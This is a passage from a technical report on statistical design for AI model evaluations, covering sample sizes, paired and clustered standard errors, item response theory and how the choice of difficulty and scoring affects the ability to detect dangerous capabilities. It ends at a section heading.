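Paired analysis requires per-item results, which developers seldom publish. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as independent because only the averages were public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for the 36 possible comparisons. Some of these gaps might have been significant in a paired analysis.

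### Miller's sample-size formula

The number of items follows from this variance and the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference, α is the false-alarm rate and β is the miss rate. The z values are the corresponding points of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for α = 5% and 0.84 for β = 20%. K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item for models A and B.

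In Miller's first case, there is no run noise and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 items. Miller later sets each model's run noise to 1/6. With one run per item, this raises the variance of each per-item difference from 1/9 to 4/9, which increases the required number of items to 3,876. The table gives results for other numbers of runs under the same assumptions.

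| Runs per item for each model | Items to detect 3 points | Total runs per model on those items | Minimum detectable effect with 198 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 3,876 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 2,423 | 4,846 | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 1,696 | 6,784 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 | 7.6 points |
| Unlimited | 969 | – | 6.6 points |

For a set of 198 items, Miller reports that using ten runs instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points (the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6). Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 6.6 points.

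Miller gives 1/9 as the value of ω² when the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, but 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. At 0.5, ω² is 1/12, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 727 items without run noise or 3,634 with one noisy run per item. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that a new evaluation needs on the order of a thousand items to detect a 3-point difference.

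These numbers are based on a 20% chance of missing a real difference. Lowering that chance to 5%, with the same false-alarm rate, takes 1,605 items instead of 969.

### How noisy real evaluations are

Miller assumed values for the variances, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated them from millions of per-item scores and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most evaluations, the paired standard error of the difference between two similar models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

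This is a convenient rule for planning. For the two models that pass 52 and 55 of 100 items, it lowers the standard error of the difference from 7 points to 5 and the minimum detectable effect from 20 points to 14. The power to detect a true lead of 3 points rises only from 7% to 9%, so 100 items are still too few even with pairing. Near a success rate of 50%, detecting 3 points with one run per item would take about 2,180 items, well below the 3,876 that follow from Miller's assumptions. A model passes many real items almost always or almost never, more than an even spread implies, and models of similar strength largely pass and fail the same ones.

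HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, illustrates the combined effect of pairing and averaging over repeated runs. Wang gives the observed gap that reaches significance for two models scoring near 50%. The minimum detectable effect in the last column is about 1.4 times that gap.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Observed gap for significance | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
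| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

The last row is so much better because run noise usually exceeded item noise once Wang paired the models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from item noise was typically less than half that from run noise. The ratio was about one sixth for two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint, tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

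It is uncertain how well this carries over to dangerous-capability evaluations. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in coding and mathematics, and Wang attributes the regularity to today's models learning from similar data by similar methods. A model with extra training in virology might do much better on some biology items and no better on others, which would raise ω². The rule fails when models score close to random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The noise is then closer to the unpaired value, because whether one model guesses an item correctly has little to do with whether the other does.

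### New items or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford T runs per model and has an unlimited supply of items. Since T = nK, the variance of the difference is

(ω²K + σ_A² + σ_B²) / T.

When the total number of runs is fixed, it is best to use as many items as possible and run each one once. Repeating items leaves fewer of them, which increases the variance that comes from which items were sampled. Under Miller's assumptions, with 1,200 runs per model, the smallest detectable difference is 5.4 percentage points for 1,200 items run once, 7.1 for 300 items run four times, and 10.4 for 100 items run twelve times.

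*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to allocate a budget of model calls on a pool of MMLU questions. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on new questions first. Once the questions had run out, the better plan spent the remaining calls on different wordings of the prompt, which at large budgets roughly halved the error compared with asking every question once under a single wording.

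In biology or cybersecurity, however, an expert has to write and check each new item, while another run costs only computing time. If an item costs c and a run costs r, and both models receive the same number of runs, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

K = √[ (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × c/(2r) ].

Under Miller's assumptions, the best number of runs per item is three when an item costs as much as six runs, and fifteen when it costs as much as 150. In the second case, using each item in ten comparisons between models cuts its cost per comparison to a tenth, which lowers the best number of runs from fifteen to about five.

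Often the item set already exists and the only choice is how many times to run it. More runs help little once the remaining run noise, (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K, is small compared with ω². The two are equal when K is the square of the ratio between their standard errors at K = 1. That ratio is at least 2 on MATH-500, which means four runs or more, and about 6 for the two related versions on SWE-bench Verified, which means around 36. With that many runs, the standard error is still 41% above the lowest value that more runs can reach, and four times as many would bring it to within 12%. Repeated runs are therefore most valuable for comparing closely related models, such as successive checkpoints of one model, because run noise is large relative to ω².

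To use these formulas, the evaluator has to estimate ω² from a pilot with at least two runs per item. The spread of the observed per-item averages overestimates ω² because it includes leftover run noise, which the evaluator has to subtract. In one of Wang's tests, with five runs per item, skipping this correction produced an error of about 70% in the estimated item noise, even with 2,000 questions.

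Miller advises against removing run noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it either always passes or always fails each item. The run noise disappears, but the item noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't reduce item noise. Wang observed a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the items at temperature 0.2 and from the runs at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature also changes the behaviour under test.

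The preference for new items assumes that each run receives a reliable score. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* for data such as posts rated for toxicity, where raters disagree and no answer key exists. In their simulations, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible than spreading the same total number of responses over more items. One of their main measures is the absolute distance between a model's average rating and the human average on each item. When each item has few ratings, that distance is mostly noise, which hides a small difference between the models, and adding items does little to reveal it. Pass-or-fail items with a reliable automatic grader avoid this problem, but attack plans that experts grade from 0 to 10 may not. For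 such plans, adding a few graders per plan could help more than adding a few plans.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far treat each item as an independent draw. But many sets contain groups of related items, such as three questions about one laboratory protocol or several flaws in the same browser component. A model that misunderstands the protocol is likely to fail all three questions about it.

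A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between items in the same group. The evaluator adds up the items' deviations from the overall average score within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares and divides by n², where n is the number of items. The square root of the result is the standard error, which equals the usual one when every group contains one item. Miller applied this method to results from Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a ratio of about 3. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which presents the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. To compare two models, the evaluator applies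 the same calculation to the per-item differences in score, so a passage that is equally hard for both models does not increase the standard error.

To plan a new set, evaluators can use an approximation from survey research. If each group has m items and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger than for independent items by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

TroubleshootingBench has three questions per protocol. If the correlation between results on questions about the same protocol (ρ) were 0.3, the standard error of Astra's score would rise from 4 points to 5, and its 12-point lead over the expert line would shrink from 3 standard errors to 2.4. If Astra always got all three questions about a protocol right or all three wrong, the standard error would be 7 points and the lead would be 1.7 standard errors.

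Scores on items from the same template can be highly correlated. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems that differ only in details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a nominal 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. With a correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation by only 2%. Generating variants of existing items is an easy way to enlarge an evaluation, but by these figures it adds almost no statistical power.

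Grouping by software project mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the typical correlation within a project was about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu resampled whole groups, which works on the same principle, and the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. With one project they never did, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu therefore takes ρ from earlier results on the same or similar items and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the factor above. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98%, and as few as three earlier systems were enough to plan for a typical new one. But ρ varies between models, so the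 evaluator should estimate it again after the test.

Paraphrases of the same question also form a group. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) looked for changes in models' safety behaviour with sets of 30 questions, each in six wordings, and counted 30 independent units instead of 180. Kaplan also compared two separate batches of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, so evaluators can use this comparison to check whether they have underestimated their noise.

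### These items or all items of the kind

Item noise belongs in the error bar only if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the items in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. For benchmark accuracy, the item-noise term ω² drops out of the variance of the difference between two models' scores, leaving only run noise.

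Whether the items are treated as fixed or as a sample of all similar items can change the conclusion. Suppose model B leads model A by 5 points on Miller's 198 items, with ten runs each. If the items are treated as fixed, the standard error is 1.3 points and B is clearly better on this set. If they are treated as a sample, the standard error is 2.7 points and the lead is not significant at the 5% level. NIST found pairs of real models whose comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, may depend on this choice in the same way.

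Most claims about dangerous capabilities concern the wider population of items. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench, for example, are already public, and the worry is what a model could do with flaws not on the list. An error bar for fixed items is right when the claim covers only the listed items, as when a regulator asks about ten named pathogens. When the n items are a random sample from a finite list of N and the claim covers the whole list, the evaluator multiplies ω² by (1 − n/N).

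Developers often publish the narrower kind of interval without making this clear. Messing notes that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and that OpenAI warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, also reflect only the variation between repeated runs. They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's wider intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to its tools, separate none.

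The same choice arises for every other part of the procedure that could have varied. Messing analysed AI judges' ratings of 141 model responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Across this analysis and one of political texts, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items would not remove the uncertainty that comes from relying on a single judge. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

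Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise came from the tested model, and that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would. The two results are compatible. Kaplan used the same judge to score a model before and after a change, so the judge's general strictness cancelled out, much as item difficulty does in a paired analysis. Messing wanted scores that would hold for other judges. An evaluator who compares two models can therefore use one judge for both, if the judge doesn't favour one model's style. The judge's strictness doesn't cancel out when a model's score is compared with a fixed cut score.

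### Small item sets

The normal approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), converts standard errors into confidence intervals, but it is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. This error is mild compared with the error from ignoring templates, but it grows as item sets shrink.

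For a single score, the Wilson interval is an easy replacement for the normal approximation. If a model passes 18 of 20 items, the normal approximation gives a range of 77% to 103%, while the Wilson interval gives 70% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely and then updates on the results. The Bayesian approach performed well in their simulations. When items were grouped, only a Bayesian analysis that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Their main simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true success rates from the same distribution it assumes. In tests with other distributions, it lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

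When two models attempt each item once, McNemar's exact test avoids the approximation. It uses only the items that exactly one model passes. If the models are equally capable, each of these items is as likely to be passed by one model as by the other. Suppose that, of the 100 items in the running example, A alone passes 7 and B alone passes 10. Seventeen fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 7 63% of the time, so these results are almost no evidence that B is better.

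No pattern of results could make that 3-item lead significant. Even in the most favourable case, where the models disagree on only three items and B passes all three, a split that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time. A lead of fewer than six items can never reach the 5% level in this test, however large the set. Chandrahas's library switches to the exact test when the models disagree on fewer than 25 items. If evaluators run items several times, they can instead use a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each item's average difference and records how often the resulting lead is at least as large as the observed one.

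#### Borrowing strength from related items

Exact methods accurately reflect the uncertainty in small samples but can't add information to them. Hierarchical models are meant to add information by using results from related items. HiBayES, the framework from the UK AI Security Institute, treats runs as nested within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and estimates all levels together. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

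The central idea is partial pooling. The estimate for each subdomain is a compromise between its own results and the overall average, and the weight on its own results is roughly

w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true success rates between subdomains and s is the standard error of this subdomain's score. Suppose a model passes 6 of 8 items on one kind of attack and about half of all items, and that τ is 10 points. The standard error for eight items is about 18 points, so w is 0.24 and the pooled estimate is 56% instead of 75%. If subdomains really do differ by about 10 points, this is a better guess on average.

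Pooling can also hide a dangerous capability. A model might be exceptionally good at one dangerous task and ordinary at the rest, and pooling would pull its high score towards the average. The assumed spread between groups also matters more when data are scarce. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume in advance that the standard deviation between domains is probably below 0.2 logits, or 5 percentage points near a success rate of 50%. The two domains were actually 1.8 logits apart, at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and with thousands of items the data easily outweighed the assumption. With 20 items per domain, the assumption would have largely determined the result. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider assumed spread and report the unpooled scores as well.

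Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing two models by their 95% intervals. The models differ if the intervals do not overlap, and they are equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If the intervals only partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. The rule for equivalence is unsafe when one model has little data. For example, a model that passes 260 of 500 items has an interval from about 48% to 56%, and one that passes 6 of 10 has an interval from about 31% to 83%. The rule would call them equivalent, even though the second model's true pass rate could be 25 points higher. The same Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the new model leads by more than a margin δ. The evaluator should call the models equivalent only if that probability and the probability that the new model trails by more than δ are both small.

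## How the mix of easy and hard items changes what a test can detect

The sample-size formulas so far start from a difference in percentage points, but how much a given improvement in ability raises the score depends on the items. Two sets with the same number of items can therefore differ severalfold in the smallest improvement they can detect.

### Signal and noise on a single item

Suppose that model B is more able than model A by a small amount, Δ logits. On any item, B's success rate exceeds A's by about Δ times the slope of the curve that relates success to ability. On the Rasch curve, this slope is P(1 − P), so the expected difference in score is

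Δ × P(1 − P).

The variance of a single pass-or-fail run is also P(1 − P). Dividing the squared signal by the variance of the noise shows how useful the item is. Per logit of ability, this gives

[P(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = P(1 − P).

This quantity is the item's Fisher information, which measures how much one run narrows the estimate of ability. It peaks at 1/4 when ability equals difficulty, where the model has even odds of passing (Truong and Koyejo, 2025, *AI Measurement Science*). *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property in terms of uncertainty, with information highest when the outcome is hardest to predict and approaching zero when the outcome is nearly certain.

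Very easy and very hard items are poor at detecting small differences because the signal shrinks faster than the noise. A gap of 0.3 logits produces a difference of 7.5 percentage points on an item that both models pass about half the time, but only 1.4 points on one they both pass about 95% of the time. The standard deviation of a run falls less sharply, from 50 points to 21.

An item's information falls fairly slowly as its pass rate moves away from 50%. An item that a model passes 30% or 70% of the time provides 84% of the maximum information, and one it passes 15% or 85% of the time provides about half.

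### Two models 0.3 logits apart

Information adds up over independent items. If a test provides total information I about a model, the standard error of the model's ability is 1/√I. For two models of similar ability that each attempt every item once, the standard error of the difference is √(2/I). A two-sided 5% test has 80% power when the true difference is 2.80 standard errors, so detecting 0.3 logits requires

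I = 2 × 2.80² / 0.3² ≈ 174.

Dividing 174 by the average information per item gives the number of items.

| Item set | Average information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| All matched to the models' ability | 0.250 | 700 |
| Spread evenly within 3 logits of it | 0.151 | 1,160 |
| Spread evenly within 6 logits of it | 0.083 | 2,100 |
| All 3 logits too easy or too hard | 0.045 | 3,860 |

Miller's formula also gives 700 as the number of matched items needed if the gap between the models is 7.5 points, the variance between repeated runs on an item is 1/4 for each model, and ω², the variance across items in the true gap between the models, is zero.

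All these figures assume an analysis that accounts for each item's difficulty, as a paired analysis does. Pairing matters most for sets with a wide range of difficulty. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent needs no extra items when every item is equally difficult, but would need about 1,920 items in total for the set that extends 3 logits either way and about 6,340 for the one that extends 6.

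They also assume that B is ahead by exactly 0.3 logits on every item. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Truong and Koyejo's online textbook, reports that Rasch curves and their two-parameter extension fit AI benchmark data well, but two models can still have different strengths. If B's lead varied from item to item with a standard deviation of one logit, the test would need about 785 matched items instead of 700. The effect is larger when evaluators repeat items. With ten runs of each, the test would need nearly 160 items instead of 70.

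#### Points and logits can give opposite advice

To compare easy and hard items fairly, an evaluator has to hold the gap in ability constant and let the gap in percentage points vary. Detecting a 3-point gap takes only about a fifth as many items near a 95% success rate as near 50%, because the noise is smaller. But that gap corresponds to more than 0.6 logits of ability near 95% and only 0.12 near 50%. An evaluator who plans in percentage points might therefore wrongly conclude that easy items are best.

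Padding a test with easy items can shrink the gap between two models' scores. Suppose two models pass 52 and 55 of 100 matched items, and the evaluator adds 200 items that both models always pass. The scores become 84% and 85%. The larger set provides exactly as much information about which model is better as the original 100 items did, although it looks more authoritative.

An average score near 50% doesn't prove that the items suit the model. A set with difficulties spread evenly from 6 logits below the model's ability to 6 logits above it averages 50%, but provides a third of the information of a matched set. A set in which the model almost always passes half the items and almost always fails the other half has the same average and also provides little information. Repeated runs help to distinguish these sets from a matched one. In the Rasch model, the average variance between runs on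 the same item, which Miller writes as σ², equals the average information per item, so a set whose results never vary between runs is probably a poor match for the model. This check can mislead when a model consistently passes one item and consistently fails another that most models find equally hard. Evaluators therefore need results from several models to estimate difficulty.

### Discrimination

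Some items separate stronger from weaker models more sharply than others. The two-parameter curve represents this with a discrimination a:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The slope is now aP(1 − P), while the variance of a run is still P(1 − P), so the information is

a²P(1 − P).

Doubling the items' discrimination quadruples the information each gives at even odds, which cuts the number of matched items needed from 700 to about 175. Halving it raises the number to about 2,800. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) gives 0.5 to 2 as the usual range of discrimination in well-maintained item collections, so the peak information of the best and worst items can differ sixteenfold.

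Ambiguous wording, inconsistent grading and software that crashes at random all lower an item's discrimination, because they make success depend less on ability. Repairing such items may take less work than writing more, especially in biology, where each new item requires an expert's time.

High discrimination helps only when the ability being measured is close to the item's difficulty. Doubling an item's discrimination makes its information curve four times as high but half as wide, so the item provides less information than before at abilities more than about 1.7 logits from its difficulty. If all the items are 3 logits too easy or too hard, doubling their discrimination raises the requirement from 3,860 to about 17,700. For the set spread evenly within 3 logits, doubling discrimination lowers the requirement from 1,160 to about 530, a smaller saving than the fourfold reduction for matched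 items.

### Guessing

The three-parameter curve allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions by adding their probability as a lower limit c:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The information becomes

a² × [(1 − P)/P] × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]².

For four equally plausible options, c is 0.25. With a discrimination of 1, the information then peaks at 0.155 instead of 0.25, so the evaluator needs about 1,130 items instead of 700, even with perfectly chosen difficulty. The number is about 850 with ten options and about 1,930 with true-or-false questions. Converting four-option questions to written answers reduces the number of items needed by almost 40%, if graders can score the answers as reliably.

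Guessing also changes which item difficulty is most informative. A four-option item gives the most information when the model's ability is about 0.3 logits above the item's difficulty, where the model passes 68% of the time. Items that are too hard are much less informative than items that are too easy, because most passes on a very hard item are lucky guesses. The evaluator needs about 5,200 items if every item is 3 logits too easy, and about 31,000 if every item is 3 logits too hard. In safety testing, evaluators tend to write very hard questions to stay ahead of the models, but with multiple-choice items it is safer to err on the easy side.

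### The test information curve

The test information curve adds up the information from every item at each level of ability and shows at which levels the test measures well. An evaluator who knows the items' difficulty and discrimination can draw the curve before any model takes the test.

One of Baker's exercises is to build a ten-item test that separates students just above an ability of −1 from those just below it. The first attempt has difficulties from −1.8 to 0 and discriminations from 1.0 to 1.5. By the formula above, the test's information at the cut score is 3.5 and the standard error is 0.53 logits. The improved version has difficulties from −1.2 to −0.8 and discriminations from 1.6 to 1.9, which raises the information to 7.9 and reduces the standard error to 0.36. Most of the gain comes from the higher discriminations. Moving all ten original items exactly to the cut score, without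 changing their discriminations, would have raised the information only to 4.0.

The improved version is worse elsewhere. Two logits above the cut score, its information is 0.9, compared with 1.3 for the first attempt.

### A peak at the cut score or an even spread

The same choice arises in a full-size evaluation of, say, 400 items with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. The evaluator can set every item's difficulty at the cut score or spread the difficulties evenly within 3 logits of it. The table gives the smallest gap between two models that each design can detect with 80% power.

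| Models' distance above the cut score | Success rate on items at the cut score | All items at the cut score | Items spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.40 logits | 0.51 logits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.49 | 0.94 |

The results are the same for models below the cut score. The peaked set is better within about 1.7 logits of the cut score, and the spread set is better beyond that.

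Concentrating items near the cut score suits a threshold decision, because precision matters only for models close enough to the cut score that a small error could change the verdict. Even a poor estimate gives the right verdict for a model 4 logits away. Comparing a model with a fixed cut score takes half as many items as comparing two models, because only one of the two quantities comes from a noisy test. About 350 items at the cut score detect a distance of 0.3 logits with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. A one-sided test that clears a model only after rejecting the hypothesis that it is dangerous needs about 275.

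Tracking progress requires precision at whatever ability level the next models reach, which favours spreading items across a range of difficulties. Baker calls such a test broad-ranged and notes that making its information curve flat conflicts with making it high. A flat curve requires items of low to moderate discrimination, with more at the extremes of difficulty than in the middle, because items at both extremes also provide information about the middle.

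In practice, an evaluator can't put every item exactly at the cut score. Collections of items rarely contain enough of the same difficulty, so Baker advises choosing those that provide the most information at the cut score. Approximate targeting requires only modestly more items. If the difficulties scatter around the target with a standard deviation of one logit, the test needs about 845 items instead of the 700 matched ones. A systematic error is more serious, because a set that is 2 logits too easy or too hard for a model at the threshold provides only 42% of the intended information there. When experts disagree about where the threshold belongs on the scale, it is sensible to spread the difficulties somewhat to guard against such an error.

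A test with mixed difficulties can measure quite well both at the cut score and at the level of current models. Suppose the best current models are 3 logits below the cut score. With all 400 items at the cut score, the information is 100 there but only 18 at the current models' level. Moving 100 items down to that level more than doubles the information there, to 39, and reduces the information at the cut score only to 80. The standard error at the cut score rises from 0.100 to 0.112 logits, a small loss of precision for being better able to track models as they approach the cut score.

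### Floors and ceilings

A test has a ceiling effect when models pass nearly every item and a floor effect when they fail nearly every item. In either case, large differences in ability produce small differences in score.

In the extreme case of a perfect score, the best-fitting ability estimate is infinite, as Baker points out, so programs that estimate ability have to set such results aside. A perfect score still gives a lower bound on ability. If a model passes 41 of 41 equally difficult items, run once each, its true success rate is at least 93% with 95% confidence, which puts its ability at least 2.6 logits above the items' difficulty. But its ability could equally be 4 or 8 logits above. Two perfect scores are therefore almost no evidence that two models are equally capable, whereas two scores of 66% on a hundred matched items would place the models within about 0.6 logits of each other.

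A score of zero out of 41 gives the corresponding upper bound of 7% on the true pass rate. This does little to help rank two weak models, but it may be enough to rule out a capability if a model at the threshold would have passed a substantial share of the items.

Models can cross the useful range of a test quickly. An item provides at least half of its maximum information over a span of about 3.5 logits. On a set of 101 microbiology questions from the UK AI Security Institute, the success rate of leading models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If the questions were equally difficult, the models' ability rose by more than 3 logits, close to the whole useful range of a set with a single difficulty. A peaked set that suits this year's decision may therefore be at its ceiling by the next decision.

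#### A benchmark as a sensor

A benchmark is like a sensor that works over a limited range. Each score gives an estimate of a model's capability, and the error bar on that estimate grows towards both ends of the range. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses S-shaped curves to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. In a simple error model built on the index, a score of 50% on the private Tier 4 problems of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, places a model at 161.6 index points, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

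The deliberately crude error model assumes that scores scatter around the curve by the same amount everywhere, although real scores scatter less near the floor and the ceiling. The model is therefore most reliable for mid-range scores, and the error of 4 points is probably too large. If the scatter shrank as it does for independent pass-or-fail items, the error at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the error at 50%.

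A benchmark of software tasks is more sensitive to a gain in coding than to a gain in mathematics, so where its useful range lies depends on the capability being measured. For dangerous capabilities, it is best to draw a separate information curve for each threshold.

### Dividing effort between current models and worse dangers

Evaluators rarely have the resources to test the whole scale of danger densely. Bova and colleagues use their model of detection rates to examine where tests should go. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume models advance one unit per period. They compare a dense set of tests with a sparse one that detects danger at a quarter of the rate.

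When the tests cover the whole scale evenly, the dense set detects the crossing half a period late on average and the sparse set one and a half periods late. The sparse set misses the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above 6, the dense set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the sparse set about 40%. If the threshold lies in that thinly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

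Concentrating tests on the most severe dangers has the opposite weakness. When nearly all the tests are above 6, evaluators seriously underestimate the danger of models below that level. They are unlikely to notice the crossing at 5 until models reach the higher tests, so they detect it about one period later than they would with even coverage.

Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should split a fixed budget between tests near the estimated level of current models and tests of more severe dangers. If they only test near current models, their estimates fall further behind, because each new set of tests starts from an estimate that is already too low. Testing only at a distant threshold hides the trend towards it, and developers may not have safeguards ready in time. Delaying the work makes it harder, since evaluators have to build the same coverage in less time and with less knowledge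 of where models are.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. Their model also uses only the most severe test a model passes, while an item response model uses every pass and failure. But the recommendation doesn't seem to depend on these details. In the 400-item example, moving a quarter of the items from the cut score to the level of current models is the same kind of split.

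### How hard dangerous-capability tests should be

Some people who work on biosecurity evaluations want tests to be much harder than usual. They argue that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but a model that passes one isn't necessarily dangerous, because the test leaves out so much of the real work. When models pass, developers can point to what was missing and move on to a harder test. If progress is fast, models may pass every available test before decision-makers accept any result as a reason for costly safeguards.

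Biology has followed this pattern. In 2024, leading models matched PhD students on difficult biology questions even though the students had an hour per question and could search the web. Sceptics could reply that models were still far worse than researchers at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored above the 80th percentile of experts on TroubleshootingBench, which tests that skill.

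The proposed solution is to agree on a convincing test in advance and work backwards from it. One version is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant would have $50,000, a basic laboratory and three months. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet.

Such a trial would resemble the threat much more closely than any written question, but it could easily have a floor effect. With 75 people in each group and a success rate of 5% without AI, the AI would have to raise success to about 20% for the trial to detect the difference with 80% power. The trial would probably miss an increase to 10%, even though that would double the number of people able to make a virus.

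Critics have raised several other objections. Both groups might do well, which would be alarming but would suggest that safeguards on AI models can do little to reduce the risk. Lack of laboratory skill may also be a weak barrier, since many people have worked in a laboratory and could teach others the basics. Critics also argue that evaluators need tests at several levels, each corresponding to a different degree of danger. The information curves support this last point, because a single very hard test provides almost no information about a model until the model is close to passing it. Hard items are also the scarcest, as METR has found with long tasks.

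The best difficulty for the items can also differ from the difficulty of the dangerous task. For the attacker with 20 attempts, a 5% chance of success each time may already be unacceptable. A model at this threshold is about 3 logits below the difficulty of the attack. Items as hard as the attack would provide only a fifth as much information about the model as items 3 logits easier, which it would pass half the time. The easier items are better for measurement, but only if they draw on the same ability as the attack. If they leave out the step at which real attackers fail, they will precisely measure a different ability. A reasonable compromise is to use mostly items that a model at the threshold would pass half the time, and to include enough full-difficulty tasks to check that success on the easier items predicts success on the attack.

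## How the choice of score changes what a test can detect

Two reasonable scores can give opposite verdicts on the same responses. Turning responses into a score, for example by relabelling or averaging them, can lose information about the model but never add any. Kaur derives this from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. How much information a score loses depends partly on how well the model performs.

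Suppose two models each attempt ten items ten times. A consistent model passes the same five items every time and always fails the other five. An erratic model passes each item on five of its ten attempts. Both have an average success rate of 50%. If the evaluator counts items passed at least once, the erratic model leads by 100% to 50%. If the evaluator counts only items passed all ten times, the consistent model leads by 50% to 0%. Now suppose each item has eight steps, and the erratic model completes seven of them in its failed attempts while the consistent model completes none in its failed attempts. Partial credit then gives the erratic model 94% and the consistent model 50%.

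Which of these scores matters depends on how the capability would cause harm.

| Score | What it measures | What it discards | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | The chance that a single attempt succeeds | Which items the model passes, and how consistently | Attacks on many targets, with one attempt at each |
| Estimated ability | Position on a scale shared by all items | Strengths and weaknesses on particular items | Harm that depends on one general skill |
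| At least one success in k runs (pass@k) | The chance that k attempts include a success | The number of successes after the first | An attacker who can retry cheaply and recognise success |
| Success in all k runs | Reliability | The number of failures after the first | An operation that a single failure would expose |
| Partial credit | How far the model gets | Whether the missing steps are the decisive ones | An attacker who can supply the missing steps |
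| Continuous score | The quality of an answer or plan | Whether the quality is high enough to cause harm | Advice that gradually improves a person's chances |

### At least one success in k runs

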